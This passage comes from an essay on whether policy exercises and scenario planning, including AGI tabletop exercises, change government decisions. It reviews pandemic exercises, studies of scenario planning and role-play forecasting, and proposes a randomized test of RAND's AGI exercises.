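Exercises are meant to influence policy more directly, but it is hard to show that they do. In *Dark Winter*, a June 2001 exercise, former American officials struggled to contain a simulated smallpox attack and ran out of vaccine. That autumn the government ordered enough vaccine for every American. Organizers of the exercise had briefed Vice President Dick Cheney in September, so it may well have contributed to the decision. But someone also began mailing anthrax to politicians and journalists that month, which would have frightened the government even without the exercise.

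A government can also learn the right lesson and fail to act on it. Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2016 in Exercise Cygnus, which found that the country wasn't ready for a severe one. By June 2020, months into the COVID-19 pandemic, officials had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations, according to evidence presented to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

Published accounts of AGI exercises cover who took part in much more detail than what they did afterwards. RAND has counted participants and hours, and published the priorities that participants suggested. The British government used its first set of AI scenarios in background papers for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but that doesn't show that the scenarios changed any decisions there. No published account appears to trace a particular law, budget or order to an AGI exercise.

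### Studies of decision quality

Researchers have tested scenario planning on subjects other than artificial general intelligence. In *Multiple scenario development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker had business students estimate uncertain quantities as ranges, and those who worked with scenarios gave wider ranges. Wider ranges are usually an improvement because people tend to be too sure of their estimates, but they are useful only if they contain the right answer more often.

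Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf came closer to measuring decisions in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013). They gave management students a business case, which some analyzed with scenario planning and others with conventional planning tools. The scenario group was less affected by framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described as a loss instead of a gain. It also scored higher on decision quality, but that score was a rating of a classroom decision and could not be checked against a real outcome.

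Studies of real companies measure results, but it is hard to tell what caused them. René Rohrbeck and Menes Kum (2018) compared how well companies prepared for the future in 2008 with their performance seven years later. The best-prepared companies were 33 percent more profitable than average. But companies that plan carefully are probably well managed in other ways, and the study covered all kinds of work on the future, not just scenarios. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) found mixed links between scenario planning and performance in an earlier study of British water companies and computer consultancies.

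The strongest evidence for role-play comes from Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong's *Role thinking* (2011). They described nine real conflicts, such as industrial disputes, without revealing who was involved, and asked people to predict what the parties decided:

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Students thinking about each side's position | 33% |
| Experts thinking about each side's position | 31% |
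| Groups acting out the conflict | 60% |

Thinking carefully about the other side's position barely improved predictions, but acting out the conflict roughly doubled the number of correct ones. This supports the argument that opponents in a game find moves a lone author would miss. But participants in these experiments chose from a short list of possible decisions, and the conflicts involved ordinary people and organisations. Players in an AGI exercise have to imagine technology that nobody has used, and an accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a good decision.

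Tetlock's experts became worse at judging probabilities after working through several detailed futures, so a scenario exercise could make officials both more open-minded and less accurate.

### Using forecasts to structure plans

Sarma and colleagues treat forecasts like scenarios and want officials to base different policies on different evidence. Governments would tighten safety and security rules as AI became more capable, but wait for actual changes in employment before adjusting policies for workers. Investment in innovation would continue regardless of the forecasts.

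The AI Futures Project's revisions show why officials shouldn't build a plan around one date. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved by about two years between January and August 2026, so a department that had budgeted around his January date would already have had to redo its budget. If it had instead planned to act when AI could complete projects lasting several weeks, it would only have had to check whether that had happened.

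Sarma and colleagues warn that officials have often ignored forecasts, and that agencies rarely combine forecasting with planning unless senior leaders require it. Their advice rests on experience in national security and on general reasoning. They don't compare agencies that followed it with agencies that didn't.

No one seems to have tested AGI exercises with even a classroom experiment like Meissner and Wulf's. RAND could run a better one because it repeats the same scenarios with many groups. It could randomly assign half of the groups to play an exercise and give the other half a written briefing with the same facts. A few months later, all of the groups would face a new crisis, and judges who didn't know which groups had played the exercise would score their decisions.

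Fifty groups would probably be enough to detect a large benefit, such as an increase from 40 to 80 percent in the share that put one agency in charge within the first hour, but far too few to detect an increase from 40 to 50 percent. Researchers would also have to follow up with participants after they returned to work to find out whether anybody wrote the missing plan or paid for the equipment they had wished for during the game.
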